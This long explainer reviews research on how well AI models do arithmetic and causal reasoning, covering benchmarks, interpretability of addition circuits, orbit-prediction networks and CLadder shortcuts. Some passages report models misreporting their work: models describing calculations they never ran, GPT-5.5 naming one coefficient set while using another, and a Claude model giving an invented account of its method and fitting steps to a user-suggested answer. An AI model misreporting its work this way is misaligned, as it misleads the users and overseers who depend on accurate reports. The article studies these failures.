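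Small models are much worse. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplications, from single digits up to 3-digit by 4-digit numbers, with answers limited to ten tokens. The models got between 25% and 61% right. Qwen3.5-2B got about two thirds of the products of one- and two-digit numbers right, but only about a quarter of the products of two 3-digit numbers. Here too, accuracy generally fell as the number of columns with carries rose, from none in 40 times 22, for example, to three in 99 times 55.

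When Qwen3.5-2B was wrong, its answer was off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, its digit was still odd when the correct digit was odd, or even when it was even, 93% of the time. Four of the nine possible wrong digits match in this way, so random guessing would do so only about 44% of the time. The model was therefore not picking digits at random. Bolton and colleagues found a weaker form of this effect in two related Qwen models, but not in the Llama or Gemma models they tested. Small errors are also a problem for users, who are less likely to notice an answer that is off by 1% than one that is wildly wrong.

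### What written reasoning changes

In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) reports an October 2026 test of models that could reason at length before answering. The 220 problems were sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits, with 20 problems at each length. Mohsenvand registered the comparison and its scoring rule in advance. Most of the models, including the strongest, could write up to 32,768 tokens, counting their reasoning. The table gives the results for five of the models.

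| Model | Sums, 10 to 100 digits | Sums, 300 digits | Sums, 1,000 digits | Products, 2 to 20 digits | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 120 of 120 | 217 of 220 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 of 60 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 120 of 120 | 216 of 220 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 120 of 120 | 207 of 220 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 120 of 120 | 199 of 220 |
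| Qwen3.5-27B | 38 of 60 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 82 of 120 | 121 of 220 |

The three leading models had no trouble at the lengths where Bie and colleagues saw earlier models fail. Part of the improvement must come from better models and part from the room to work, but we cannot tell from the two tests how much each contributed.

The multiplication results are more impressive. A model that got 99.9% of its single-digit products right and never checked its work would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of getting all 20 of the longest problems right. Four models got all 20 right, so they either make errors much less often than that or catch the errors they make.

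Even one slip in 20,000 columns would spoil about one in 20 sums of 1,000 digits, which is roughly GPT-6.1 Sol's failure rate at that length. Most of Gemini 4 Argon's errors came from running out of tokens, which a user would notice. The errors of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 would be harder to spot, because these models finished well within the limit and their wrong answers looked like their right ones. Some wrong answers had a single wrong digit and others had hundreds.

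Each model attempted each problem only once, so the one-point gap between GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 is not meaningful. A model with a true error rate of 1% or even 2% could also plausibly get 120 products in a row right. Mohsenvand was comparing these models with his own system, described below, but he fixed the problems and scoring in advance, which limits how much his stake in the outcome could have influenced the result.

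An informal test also points to fast progress. sanand0 (2025), in *LLM Mental Math*, asked 67 models to do seven multiplications five times each, from 12 × 12 up to the product of two 9-digit numbers. In May 2025 no model got the hardest one right. In June 2026 GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right. However, the comparison is weaker than it looks, because the software in the 2025 run had rounded the "correct" answer to the hardest problem and could have marked an exact answer as wrong, and sanand0 did not retest the older models. OpenAI's reasoning models already had full marks on the six easier products in 2025.

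Written reasoning helps only models that can use it effectively. Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest model in Mohsenvand's comparison, solved 23 of the 220 problems without written reasoning and only 3 with it, because it kept writing until it ran out of tokens. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) examines when this skill appears, using Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published versions from three successive stages of training: imitating example answers, learning from preferences between answers, and receiving rewards for answers that a program can check. On sums of 2 to 6 digits, written reasoning clearly improved accuracy only after the last stage, by 6.2 percentage points.

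Dalton counted only problems on which the model finished its reply both with and without reasoning. On these problems, the gain from reasoning was not significantly larger after the last stage of training than after the first. Dalton found clearer evidence by giving the final version's reasoning to the two earlier versions, which also became more accurate. The last stage apparently improved the reasoning the model writes more than its ability to use that reasoning.

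### Why tests cannot certify a model that rereads its own steps

A perfect score on 120 multiplication problems doesn't guarantee a correct answer to the next one. Mohsenvand's own system, Sketchpad, avoids this problem by limiting the model's input. It is a language model with 0.8 billion parameters that does arithmetic on a grid, as a child does on squared paper. At each step the model receives an operation and a picture of three squares, which might hold two digits and a carry. It outputs the result, and ordinary software writes it on the grid and moves on to the next three squares.

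The model's output depends only on the operation and the squares it is given, and only 2,446 combinations of these are possible. If the model handles all of them correctly and the surrounding software works as intended, the answers will be right for numbers of any length. Mohsenvand checked all 2,446 on the laptop that ran the model, and the system then solved all 220 problems.

A model that uses written reasoning is different, because at every step it can reread everything it has written so far. Mohsenvand proves that no finite set of tests can certify such a model. For any such set, the computer-checked proof describes a simple network that passes every test and then fails on a longer run.

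The network's task is just to repeat the letter u at every step. One part of it looks up the previous letter and gives that letter a score of R. Another part gives a score to the wrong letter, v, and this score grows with the amount of text already written. The network outputs whichever letter has the higher score. Suppose the examiner tests every run of up to 100 steps. Then there is a network in which the score of v at step i is

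R × (4i + 8) / (2i + 211).

At step 1 this is about 0.06R, and at step 100 it is 0.993R, so the network writes u at both steps. At step 102 it is 1.002R, so the network writes v and repeats that wrong letter from then on. If the examiner extends the tests to 1,000 steps, replacing 211 with 2,011 moves the first mistake to step 1,002. For any limit the examiner chooses, there is a network whose first mistake comes after it.

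This theorem limits what tests can prove about a model, but it doesn't show that GPT-6.1 Sol or any other real model has a fault of this kind. Analysing the network could still prove a model correct at every length, by showing that earlier text can never shift any score by as much as half of the right answer's lead. The limit also isn't special to neural networks, since a finite number of tests couldn't certify a human bookkeeper either. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to rely on an unchecked model where a single wrong digit would have serious consequences, but it gives little support to the claim that models cannot do arithmetic.

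The guarantee for Sketchpad is also narrow, because it covers adding numbers but not choosing which numbers to add. Mohsenvand trained a version of the model that holds a conversation and uses the grid when it needs an exact result. This version set up the wrong calculation for about 7% of word problems, and it scored 5.8 points lower than the original model on a standard set of school word problems.

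### Calculating with code

A model that hands its calculations to a Python interpreter can still have difficulty working out what to calculate. Bie and colleagues found that code corrected almost all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's long additions, but the problems in that test stated what to calculate. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used 436 problems from textbooks on the atmosphere and the environment, in which the model had to work this out. For each problem, the model had to write a Python function, which the interpreter ran to produce the answer.

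The best system, GPT-5.5 with reasoning, got 97.6% right, and the weakest general-purpose model got 41.1%. Answers within 5% of the correct value counted as right, so the test measures the ability to choose and carry out a method more than the ability to get exact digits. Capable models were only slightly more accurate using code than reasoning in ordinary language. Code helped most with problems that need repeated calculation. In one, the formula for a particle's size includes a correction that depends on the size, so the solver has to guess a value, improve it and repeat. Models working in words often stopped after one round, while a program can repeat the calculation until the value settles.

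Running the code also showed what each model had calculated, which was not always what it reported. Ran and colleagues confirmed ten cases, all from smaller models, in which a model described a calculation it had never done. They searched for suspicious wording in the replies, so they could have missed cases in the leading models.

A milder problem affected a leading model. One question concerns smoke spreading downwind on a completely overcast night, and it specifies which set of coefficients to use for the width of the plume. GPT-5.5 said it was using that set but calculated with a different one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went wrong earlier, by assuming that the air is always stable at night. Cloud slows the cooling of the ground, so the standard rules class the air on an overcast night as neutral. Across all the models, only 2 of 48 attempts at this question succeeded. Python would carry out the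 wrong calculation correctly, and the precise result may make the error harder to see.

The team also rewrote some problems so that the usual method no longer applied. Weaker systems failed up to 36% of the altered problems whose originals they could solve, while the strongest failed 3%. In the clearest case, seven of the nine systems gave the wrong answer that the researchers had predicted from the usual method. Ran and colleagues conclude that leading models are now limited less by calculation than by judgement about which method fits the case. This weakness could matter a great deal in practice, but it is separate from arithmetic ability.

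### Advanced mathematics

AI systems have trouble with long sums but can contribute to mathematical research, so they do not seem to learn mathematics in the same order as people. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, reports a score of 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 83.0%. GPT-6 Astra also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

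Two months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's model. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

These results are consistent with the mistakes in addition. A proof may contain no long sums, and a model can use a program for any it does contain. More importantly, proofs can be checked. Someone searching for a proof can discard a thousand failed attempts and keep the one that passes, so a high failure rate only makes the search slower. A model that has to add two 1,000-digit numbers in one attempt, with nothing to check the result, needs to get every digit right. Poor arithmetic is therefore weak evidence about whether a system can do advanced mathematics,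 and a system that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis may still get a long sum wrong.

### Best performance and consistency

Most tests report how often a model is right on a single try, which can hide unreliability. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, contrast the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the elementary mistakes that leading models still make. Their test has 136 easy tasks, each in four versions with different names, wording or pictures, for a total of 544 questions. The models had no tools. Under the strictest score, a model solves a task only if it answers all four versions correctly on four tries each, or 16 times in total.

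Whether the models can do these tasks depends heavily on which score we use. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single answers right and solved 92.4% of the groups by the strict standard. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.4% and 73.7% on the same two measures, and the smaller GPT-6 Luna scored 74.8% and 25.6%. If one correct answer in 16 is enough to count a group as solved, every model solved at least 98% of the groups.

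A low strict score can come from occasional slips anywhere or from a few questions that a model always gets wrong. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were spread at random, with a 2.2% chance of error on each answer, it would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). Its actual score of 92.4% is higher because its mistakes are concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always fails. Users can catch a random slip by asking again and comparing the answers, but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

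Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to errors in reading images, not to arithmetic. In the group of tasks that covers mathematics and following simple procedures, GPT-6.2 Astra met the strict standard 98.3% of the time, Claude Fable 5.2 83.3% and GPT-6 Luna 30.0%. Written reasoning mattered here too. When the researchers lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score on these tasks dropped from 97.5% to 55.1%. Small models also made errors that more knowledge would not fix. In 42 of 132 failures on simple text procedures, most of them from small models, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

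These figures are weak evidence about everyday arithmetic, because only 12 of the 544 questions are plain calculations. The test also includes only questions that at least one of the models used for selection had failed at least once, so it makes models look less reliable than they would be on ordinary questions. People working without a calculator got 91% of the original questions right.

### When "AI cannot do basic arithmetic" is true

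The claim is true of many models that have to answer immediately, especially small ones. Some recent large models are exceptions when multiplying 4-digit numbers, but a model that gives good immediate answers to one kind of problem may not do so for another.

If "basic arithmetic" means calculations of the size people do on paper, the claim is false for leading models that can write out their working. It is true only if we require exact answers on sums of several hundred digits or a guarantee that the model will never make a mistake, and people working by hand would fail both standards.

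For a system that can run code, the claim is close to false for numbers of any length. The model might still not use the tool, or might ask for the wrong calculation or copy the result wrongly. A sceptic who bases a prediction about AI systems on their arithmetic therefore has to explain why the system would have no calculator. Networks trained specifically to multiply can fail for reasons that researchers have traced to the training process, but such failures do not carry over to a system that can call Python.

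## What is found inside networks

Test scores show how often a network is right, but not how it gets its answers. To study that, researchers look at its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token and passes to the next layer.

### How researchers study activations

The simplest tool is a probe. Researchers run the network on thousands of problems, record the activations at one point in it, and look for a simple formula that computes some quantity from them, such as the carry in a multiplication. If the formula also works on new problems, the activations contain that quantity.

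Researchers change the activations to find out whether the network also uses the quantity. In activation patching, they run the network on two problems, copy the activations at one place from the first run into the second, and see how the second answer changes. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, did this with a small network that multiplies four-digit numbers. They paired problems whose digit products in the thousands column nearly always had the same total, but where the carry into that column was 5 in the first problem and 10 in the second. They copied the activations at the single token just before the thousands digit. In up to 84% of cases, the network then wrote the digit that a carry of 5 would give. The network clearly uses those activations, but because the column totals matched, they could represent the total including the carry rather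 than the carry alone.

In many studies, researchers train small networks from scratch on a task they already know how to solve step by step. They control everything the network learns from and know which intermediate results to look for.

### Why ordinary training fails at multiplication

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. It had to answer directly, starting with the units digit. It got about 81% of individual digits right, but less than 1% of whole products. A 12-layer network did no better.

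One of their examples, 8,331 × 5,015 = 41,779,965, shows what makes the task hard. Each column adds up products of single digits, plus the carry from the column to its right:

| Column | Products of digits | Carry in | Running sum | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1×5 = 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Tens | 1×1 + 3×5 = 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 1×0 + 3×1 + 3×5 = 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| Thousands | 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 = 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 |
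| Ten thousands | 3×5 + 3×0 + 8×1 = 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 |
| Hundred thousands | 3×5 + 8×0 = 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| Millions | 8×5 = 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| Ten millions | none | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If we number the digits from the right, starting at 0, the running sum in column k is

ĉ_k = Σ_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + ⌊ĉ_{k−1} / 10⌋,

and the digit written is the remainder when we divide ĉ_k by 10. The units digit depends on a single product, but the thousands digit depends on ten: four in its own column and six more through the carry. The digits already written don't reveal the carry. In the example, the hundreds and thousands columns both show a 9, but one carries 1 and the other carries 4.

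The network soon learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the hundreds digit, but it never learned the four digits in between. Training changes a network's parameters in small steps that reduce its error. Bai and colleagues conclude that this network got stuck in a local optimum, where no small step reduces the error further. To get out, it would have had to combine many products at once.

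A network of the same design learned the task when its training began with worked steps. At first, each example included the partial products and running totals, so 12 × 34 came with the working "48 + 360 (408)". On each pass through the data, the team deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the problem and the answer were left. After 13 passes, the network answered 1,000 new problems directly and got them all right.

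This network stores products of digits and retrieves them later, using attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. In the first layer, each head picks out one digit from each number, and the activations at that token then hold the information about their product. The second layer collects the products needed for a column from those tokens. For the hundreds digit of the answer, it retrieves one product stored at the units digit of the second number and two stored at its hundreds digit. It also retrieves the two products of the tens column, which help determine the carry. A probe could read the running sum from this network much more accurately than from the network that had failed.

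To check that the failed network had lacked the running sum, Bai and colleagues added a second training target. At each digit of the answer, a simple formula had to predict the running sum from the activations of two heads in the second layer. With this extra signal and no worked steps, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy, which showed that its earlier failure came from the training rather than the design. The team acknowledges that this remedy works only for multiplication.

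Changing the format can also help. When Satariyan and colleagues put a space between the digits, the accuracy of their six-layer network rose from 1% to 89% in the best of three runs, and to 80% and 78% in the other two. They suspect that each space gives the network a place to compute the next digit without also having to represent the previous one. They trained the version without spaces only once, and their training data included extra problems with many carries, so the comparison with Bai and colleagues' networks is loose.

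Press coverage made the multiplication study sound like a test of leading chatbots. The University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* said that "even state-of-the-art systems fail" at multiplying four-digit numbers. But the networks that failed in the study had 2 to 12 layers and had been trained only to answer this kind of problem directly. Bai and colleagues cite earlier failures by GPT-4 and a large Llama model, but add that some newer commercial models succeed, possibly by using tools. Three of the large models that Baherwani and colleagues tested got more than 95% of such products right when answering directly. The University of Chicago article also attributes the failures to the lack of an architecture that can store and retrieve intermediate results, although networks with the same architecture both failed and succeeded.

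### The order in which networks learn digits

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits each. The networks learned the thousands digit first and the units digit last, even when the team reversed the answers so that the units came first. We might have expected the opposite order, since people add and multiply from the units leftward. When the task was to multiply a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit, the networks learned from both ends towards the middle. Satariyan and colleagues saw the same pattern in four-digit multiplication.

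The proposed explanation is that the network learns the most accessible correlations first. A large leading digit in one of the four numbers makes a large total more likely. The units digit of one number, by itself, gives no information about the units digit of the total, because the other three numbers are equally likely to shift it to any value. Once the network can predict the carry, that digit becomes informative. Suppose the four units digits produce a carry of 3, which means they add up to between 30 and 36. If one of them is a 3, the others must all be 9s, so the units digit of the total is 0.

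To test the explanation, the team replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one. The network then failed to learn any of the lower digits, although they were still correct in the training data. It also failed to learn them when the thousands digit was correct but did not count towards the training error.

Skills that a network learns at the same time can also interfere with one another. One network learning to compare numbers temporarily got worse at telling apart numbers with different thousands digits while it was learning when to answer "equal". Networks trained to sort numbers sometimes mixed digits from different numbers, so that 5293 and 5241 might come out as 5291 and 5243.

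A network that learns from correlations may also fail outside the range of its training examples. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, found that networks trained to add were almost perfect on numbers of the lengths used in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research often extended the range, but none prevented the collapse. Long carries cause errors even within the range. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) describes a small network that failed on 77,778 + 22,222, where the carry runs through every column.

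### How large models add

Large language models learn arithmetic from a wide variety of text, and their methods look different from those of the small networks. In 2025 Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models adds 36 and 59 when it answers directly. The model uses two routes at once. One adds rough values and arrives at about 92, while the other deals only with the last digits. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a feature (a pattern of activity that responds to something recognisable) that is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9 and favours answers ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

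When Anthropic's researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing the sums. In another case, a user suggested an answer to a harder problem, and the model settled on that number and then found steps that led to it. So a model's account of its method is poor evidence about its internal computation. Some written reasoning does affect the answer, however, since He and colleagues found that models often fail when someone erases it.

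In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three medium-sized models all represent numbers on a helix. The helix circles around, which can track repeating properties such as the last digit, while also climbing steadily as the numbers grow. They propose that the models add by turning these circles, much as we add hours on a clock face. The method isn't fully reliable, as one of the three models, GPT-J, gets only 80.5% of two-digit sums right, according to IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics.

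The AI company Goodfire found a similar mechanism in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. As Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026) explains, the model solves several small problems at once, each on a circle of a different size. For 36 + 59 they would be:

- on a circle of 2: 0 + 1 = 1, so the answer is odd
- on a circle of 5: 1 + 4 = 5, which is back at 0
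- on a circle of 10: 6 + 9 = 15, which lands on 5
- on a circle of 100: 36 + 59 = 95

The circle of 100 would be enough if it were exact, but Goodfire suspects that large circles are imprecise and that the small ones help tell neighbouring numbers apart. The model uses the same mechanism for dates. To find the month six months after August, it turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns that into February. When the researchers altered the activations on the circles, the model named a different month. However, they had to make the signal many times stronger than normal, so they regard their account as incomplete.

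Nikankin and colleagues, whose work Satariyan and colleagues summarise, describe arithmetic in large models as a "bag of heuristics". They found many partial rules, each responding to inputs in a certain range, but no part of the network dedicated to passing carries from one digit to the next. For example, one rule might favour answers in the nineties and another might favour answers ending in 5. Together they would pick out 95, although neither rule performs addition.

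These accounts may be compatible, since a circle that tracks last digits could be built from many partial rules. Some of the differences may also come from the methods. Anthropic's analysis relies on a second, simpler network that imitates the first. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* applied this technique to how GPT-2 compares two numbers. The technique found meaningful structure, but may have divided up the computation differently from an earlier analysis. None of the accounts includes a procedure that passes a carry through a long row of columns. That fits the errors Bie and colleagues found in long sums, although the studies of internal mechanisms used only short ones.

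### A network that predicts orbits without Newton's law

The same gap between good answers and the method behind them appears in research on causal understanding. Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets because he had found that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on mass and distance, and his laws also apply to problems that Kepler's ellipses do not cover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer would also go from predicting orbits to learning the force behind them. They trained one with 109 million parameters on orbits from ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' next positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

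The researchers then trained the network a little further, to output the force on a planet. If it had learned something like Newton's mechanics, it should need only a few examples. They gave it the correct force at 1% of the positions in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. Next they trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its output. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where r is distance. For five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include distance. When the program instead fitted a formula to the predictions of a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

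Networks trained on records of the board game Othello had a similar limitation. When trained further to reconstruct the board from the moves, they often got the board wrong, but the wrong board allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The networks had learned just enough about the board to predict a legal move.

The orbit network was trained only on coordinates, so the title of MIT's article about the study, *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, could give the wrong impression. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to estimate it at the others. Most results were poor, but the researchers had not told the models that the numbers were forces.

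### Changing the training changes what the network learns

The failure to find Newton's law depended on how the network was trained. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to the original network's input, which encoded each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. At the start of training, the network's representations of tokens for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, it represented space only roughly, which made it hard to work out distances, let alone forces.

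Liu and colleagues therefore gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors now built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. To teach the network to recover from errors, they added random noise to the positions during training. Finally, they limited how much of the past the network could see. Under Newton's laws, a planet's position and velocity are enough to predict its motion, and two recent positions are enough to estimate both.

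| Positions the network can see | How well probes read the force (R²) | How well probes read the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network given a long history fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, and made better forecasts than the one given a short history, which computed something close to Newton's force. Training that rewards only accurate forecasts therefore need not favour Newton's method, and a network that doesn't use it may still have a good model of a different kind. Richens and Everitt's theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns agents that cope with many kinds of interference, and the planets in this experiment moved without interference.

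The result is narrower than Newton's law. The central mass was the same in every orbit, so the force depended only on the planet's position and the network never had to account for mass. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes and did not test whether altering the activations that represent the force would change the predicted orbit.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the tokens and added a training target instead. The network had to predict the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, as well as its next position. Over five training runs, this cut the average squared error of its forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14 square astronomical units. A comparison target that does not stay constant raised the average error to 2.02, but the results varied so much that angular momentum did better in only three of the five paired runs.

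The networks still had trouble learning forces from a few examples. The best version used positions relative to the star and had an extra training target for how its activations change over time. It raised the average agreement between the predicted and true force directions from 0.34 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement. This result comes from a single training run.

### Training on artificial worlds

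Orbits involve only one law, but *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, used worlds with many causal links. The researchers generated structural causal models in which every variable is either true or false and depends on its causes by a logical rule. They turned examples from these worlds into text, trained language models on it, and then asked the models about associations and interventions. Because the researchers had invented the worlds, the models could not have read the answers anywhere else.

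The models learned individual causal links and coped with changed conditions if their training had included some examples of them. But they had difficulty combining links into new chains, handling scenarios with a new structure, and applying what they had learned in one task to a related one. For instance, a model might learn that a switch starts a pump and that the pump fills a tank, but fail to work out what the switch does to the tank. The researchers conclude that the models absorb local causal information without forming an accurate model of the whole.

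In Zečević and colleagues' test, GPT-4 had no difficulty with short chains of invented causes, but the question stated every link. Models seem to combine facts given in the prompt more easily than facts learned in training. The weakness may therefore matter less when a system has the relevant documents in its prompt or can look them up. More varied training may also help, as Astorga and colleagues found when they trained models on simulated causal systems.

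### From small networks to the largest

A network's failure on new tasks is evidence that it lacks an accurate causal model, or at least does not use one, but it does not show what the network has instead. Probes can find a representation of a cause, but Vafa and colleagues point out that when several descriptions of the world can be read from the same activations, probing cannot determine which one the network uses. The best evidence for an internal model combines three results: a probe finds the variable, altering it changes the answer as the causal relationship implies, and the network uses it in tasks it was not trained on. Researchers have the first two results for the carry in multiplication, but only the first for the force in the orbit networks.

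Findings about small networks may not apply to the largest models, partly because the training is so different. The orbit network was trained only on coordinates, while a large language model is trained on text that states Newton's law many times. The multiplication networks were trained on one type of problem, while a large model's training also includes easier products and worked examples, which were what let the small network succeed. Comparing 2 layers with 12 is also a very limited test of size. Bai and colleagues cite a model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% on multiplication.

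Large models can also avoid the difficulty by writing out their steps. When Satariyan and colleagues let their small network do this, it got every product right. They excluded that version from their analysis because the working was in the text, which left nothing to find inside the network.

The successes of small networks may not extend to large models either. Some small networks have a clear internal carry, but Nikankin and colleagues found none in the models they studied. Some weaknesses seem to persist at larger sizes. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues report similar interference between skills in larger networks, in networks that had already learned from ordinary text, and in networks that write out their steps. Outside researchers cannot examine the activations of the leading commercial models, so they learn about large models mostly from open ones such as Llama 3.1 8B and from what developers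 publish about their own.

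## Written tests of causal reasoning

Researchers also test causal understanding by giving models written questions about cause and effect. In 2023 such tests seemed to give conflicting results. Kıcıman and colleagues reported that language models did well at judging familiar pairs of causes and effects. Models did much worse on two tests of formal reasoning from the same year, Corr2Cause and CLadder. In Corr2Cause, models judge whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. CLadder consists of yes-or-no questions at all three of Pearl's levels. Yu and Zhou (2026) note in *Caliper* that GPT-4 answered 62% of these correctly in the original CLadder study. Guessing would have got about half right.

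Both findings can be true, because a model may know from its training text that smoking causes cancer and still be unable to calculate a treatment's effect from a list of percentages. Scores on CLadder have risen a great deal since then, and researchers now disagree about whether the models have learned to reason about causes or have learned patterns specific to the test.

### A CLadder question and its solution

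A CLadder question describes an imaginary world and its causal links, gives some probabilities, and asks for a yes or a no. In one that Yu and Zhou print, doctors assign a drug treatment to some patients. The assignment affects whether patients take all their assigned drugs, which may in turn affect whether they have freckles. Something unobserved affects both. The question supplies these figures:

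| | Patients not assigned the treatment | Patients assigned the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Have freckles | 30% | 29% |
| Take all assigned drugs | 18% | 59% |

Will taking all the assigned drugs increase the chance of freckles?

Comparing patients who take the drugs with patients who don't would be misleading, because the unobserved factor is a confounder. The adjustment formula from the kidney-stone example cannot help either, since nobody has measured that factor. But the assignment can affect freckles only through the drugs. So we can divide its effect on freckles by its effect on taking the drugs, which is the formula that He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*, use for a CLadder question of the same form:

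(0.29 − 0.30) / (0.59 − 0.18) = −0.01 / 0.41 ≈ −0.024

Taking the drugs lowers the chance of freckles by about 2.4 percentage points, so the answer is no. (Strictly, this is the average effect for all patients only under a further assumption, such as that the drugs affect everyone equally. CLadder takes this for granted.)

There is also a much easier way to get the answer, which is to notice that the second percentage in the question, 29, is smaller than the first, 30.

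### Shortcuts in the wording

A computer program writes CLadder's questions, so researchers can generate new ones that no model has seen. For *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions. With written reasoning, GPT-5.5 got 94.7% of them right, GPT-5.6 Sol 93.5% and GPT-5.2 91.7%.

But new questions can follow old patterns. Clarke and colleagues tested how well a program could answer using those patterns alone. They trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. It received no description of the causal links, only superficial facts about each question, such as its length, whether the first probability was larger than the second, and whether phrases like "increase" or "less likely" appeared. It correctly answered 86.8% of the questions left out of its training.

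Comparing the first two probabilities gives the right answer to nearly all questions about the average effect of a treatment, even those with as many as seven probabilities. It fails on another question that Yu and Zhou print, in which the first two percentages rise from 71 to 76. The correct answer is no, because the second pair falls from 48 to 8, which makes the ratio negative.

Another pattern involves colliders, which are shared effects of two causes. Suppose a hospital admits people who have flu or a broken leg. Among its patients, those without flu are more likely to have a broken leg, although neither condition affects the other. CLadder's collider questions give a correlation and ask whether it means that one thing affects the other. The answer is always no, or yes if the question asks whether it does *not* affect the other. The classifier got all of these questions right from the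 wording.

Language models can learn the patterns too. Clarke and colleagues trained four open models, which had probably never seen CLadder, to give direct answers to its public questions. All four scored between 52% and 64% before training, above 80% on the new questions after 2,000 examples, and above 94% after 16,000. The smallest, with only 3 billion parameters, ended up well ahead of GPT-5.5, which scored 81.4% without written reasoning. Such a small model is much more likely to have picked up patterns than to have learned to do ten kinds of causal calculation without writing anything down.

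Copies of CLadder have spread across public websites, so many developers of recent models could have trained on it without intending to. Clarke and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced text in CLadder's style unprompted. They conclude that the leading models most likely score high because they have learned superficial patterns from such copies. An earlier study, which they also cite, had ranked CLadder among the tests least prone to shortcuts, so passing one check for shortcuts does not guarantee that a benchmark will pass a more thorough one.

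### Whether leading models rely on the shortcuts

The classifier shows that a system could get a high score without causal reasoning. To find out whether leading models do so, Clarke and colleagues deleted parts of the questions. Each question opens by stating background conditions, such as the absence of other influences on the outcome, and describing the causal links. Removing either or both lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When the researchers removed some or all of the probabilities, which should make the answer impossible to calculate, the models were still right 61% to 71% of the time.

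These results are less damaging than they look. About a quarter of the questions don't need the causal links, because they ask only about overall probabilities or correlations, which anyone can calculate from the figures given. In other questions, the choice of figures reveals the method. Someone who saw only the four percentages in the freckles question could guess that the solution divides one difference by the other, because there is little else to do with them. A reader who knows the usual solutions could therefore reconstruct much of what the team deleted.

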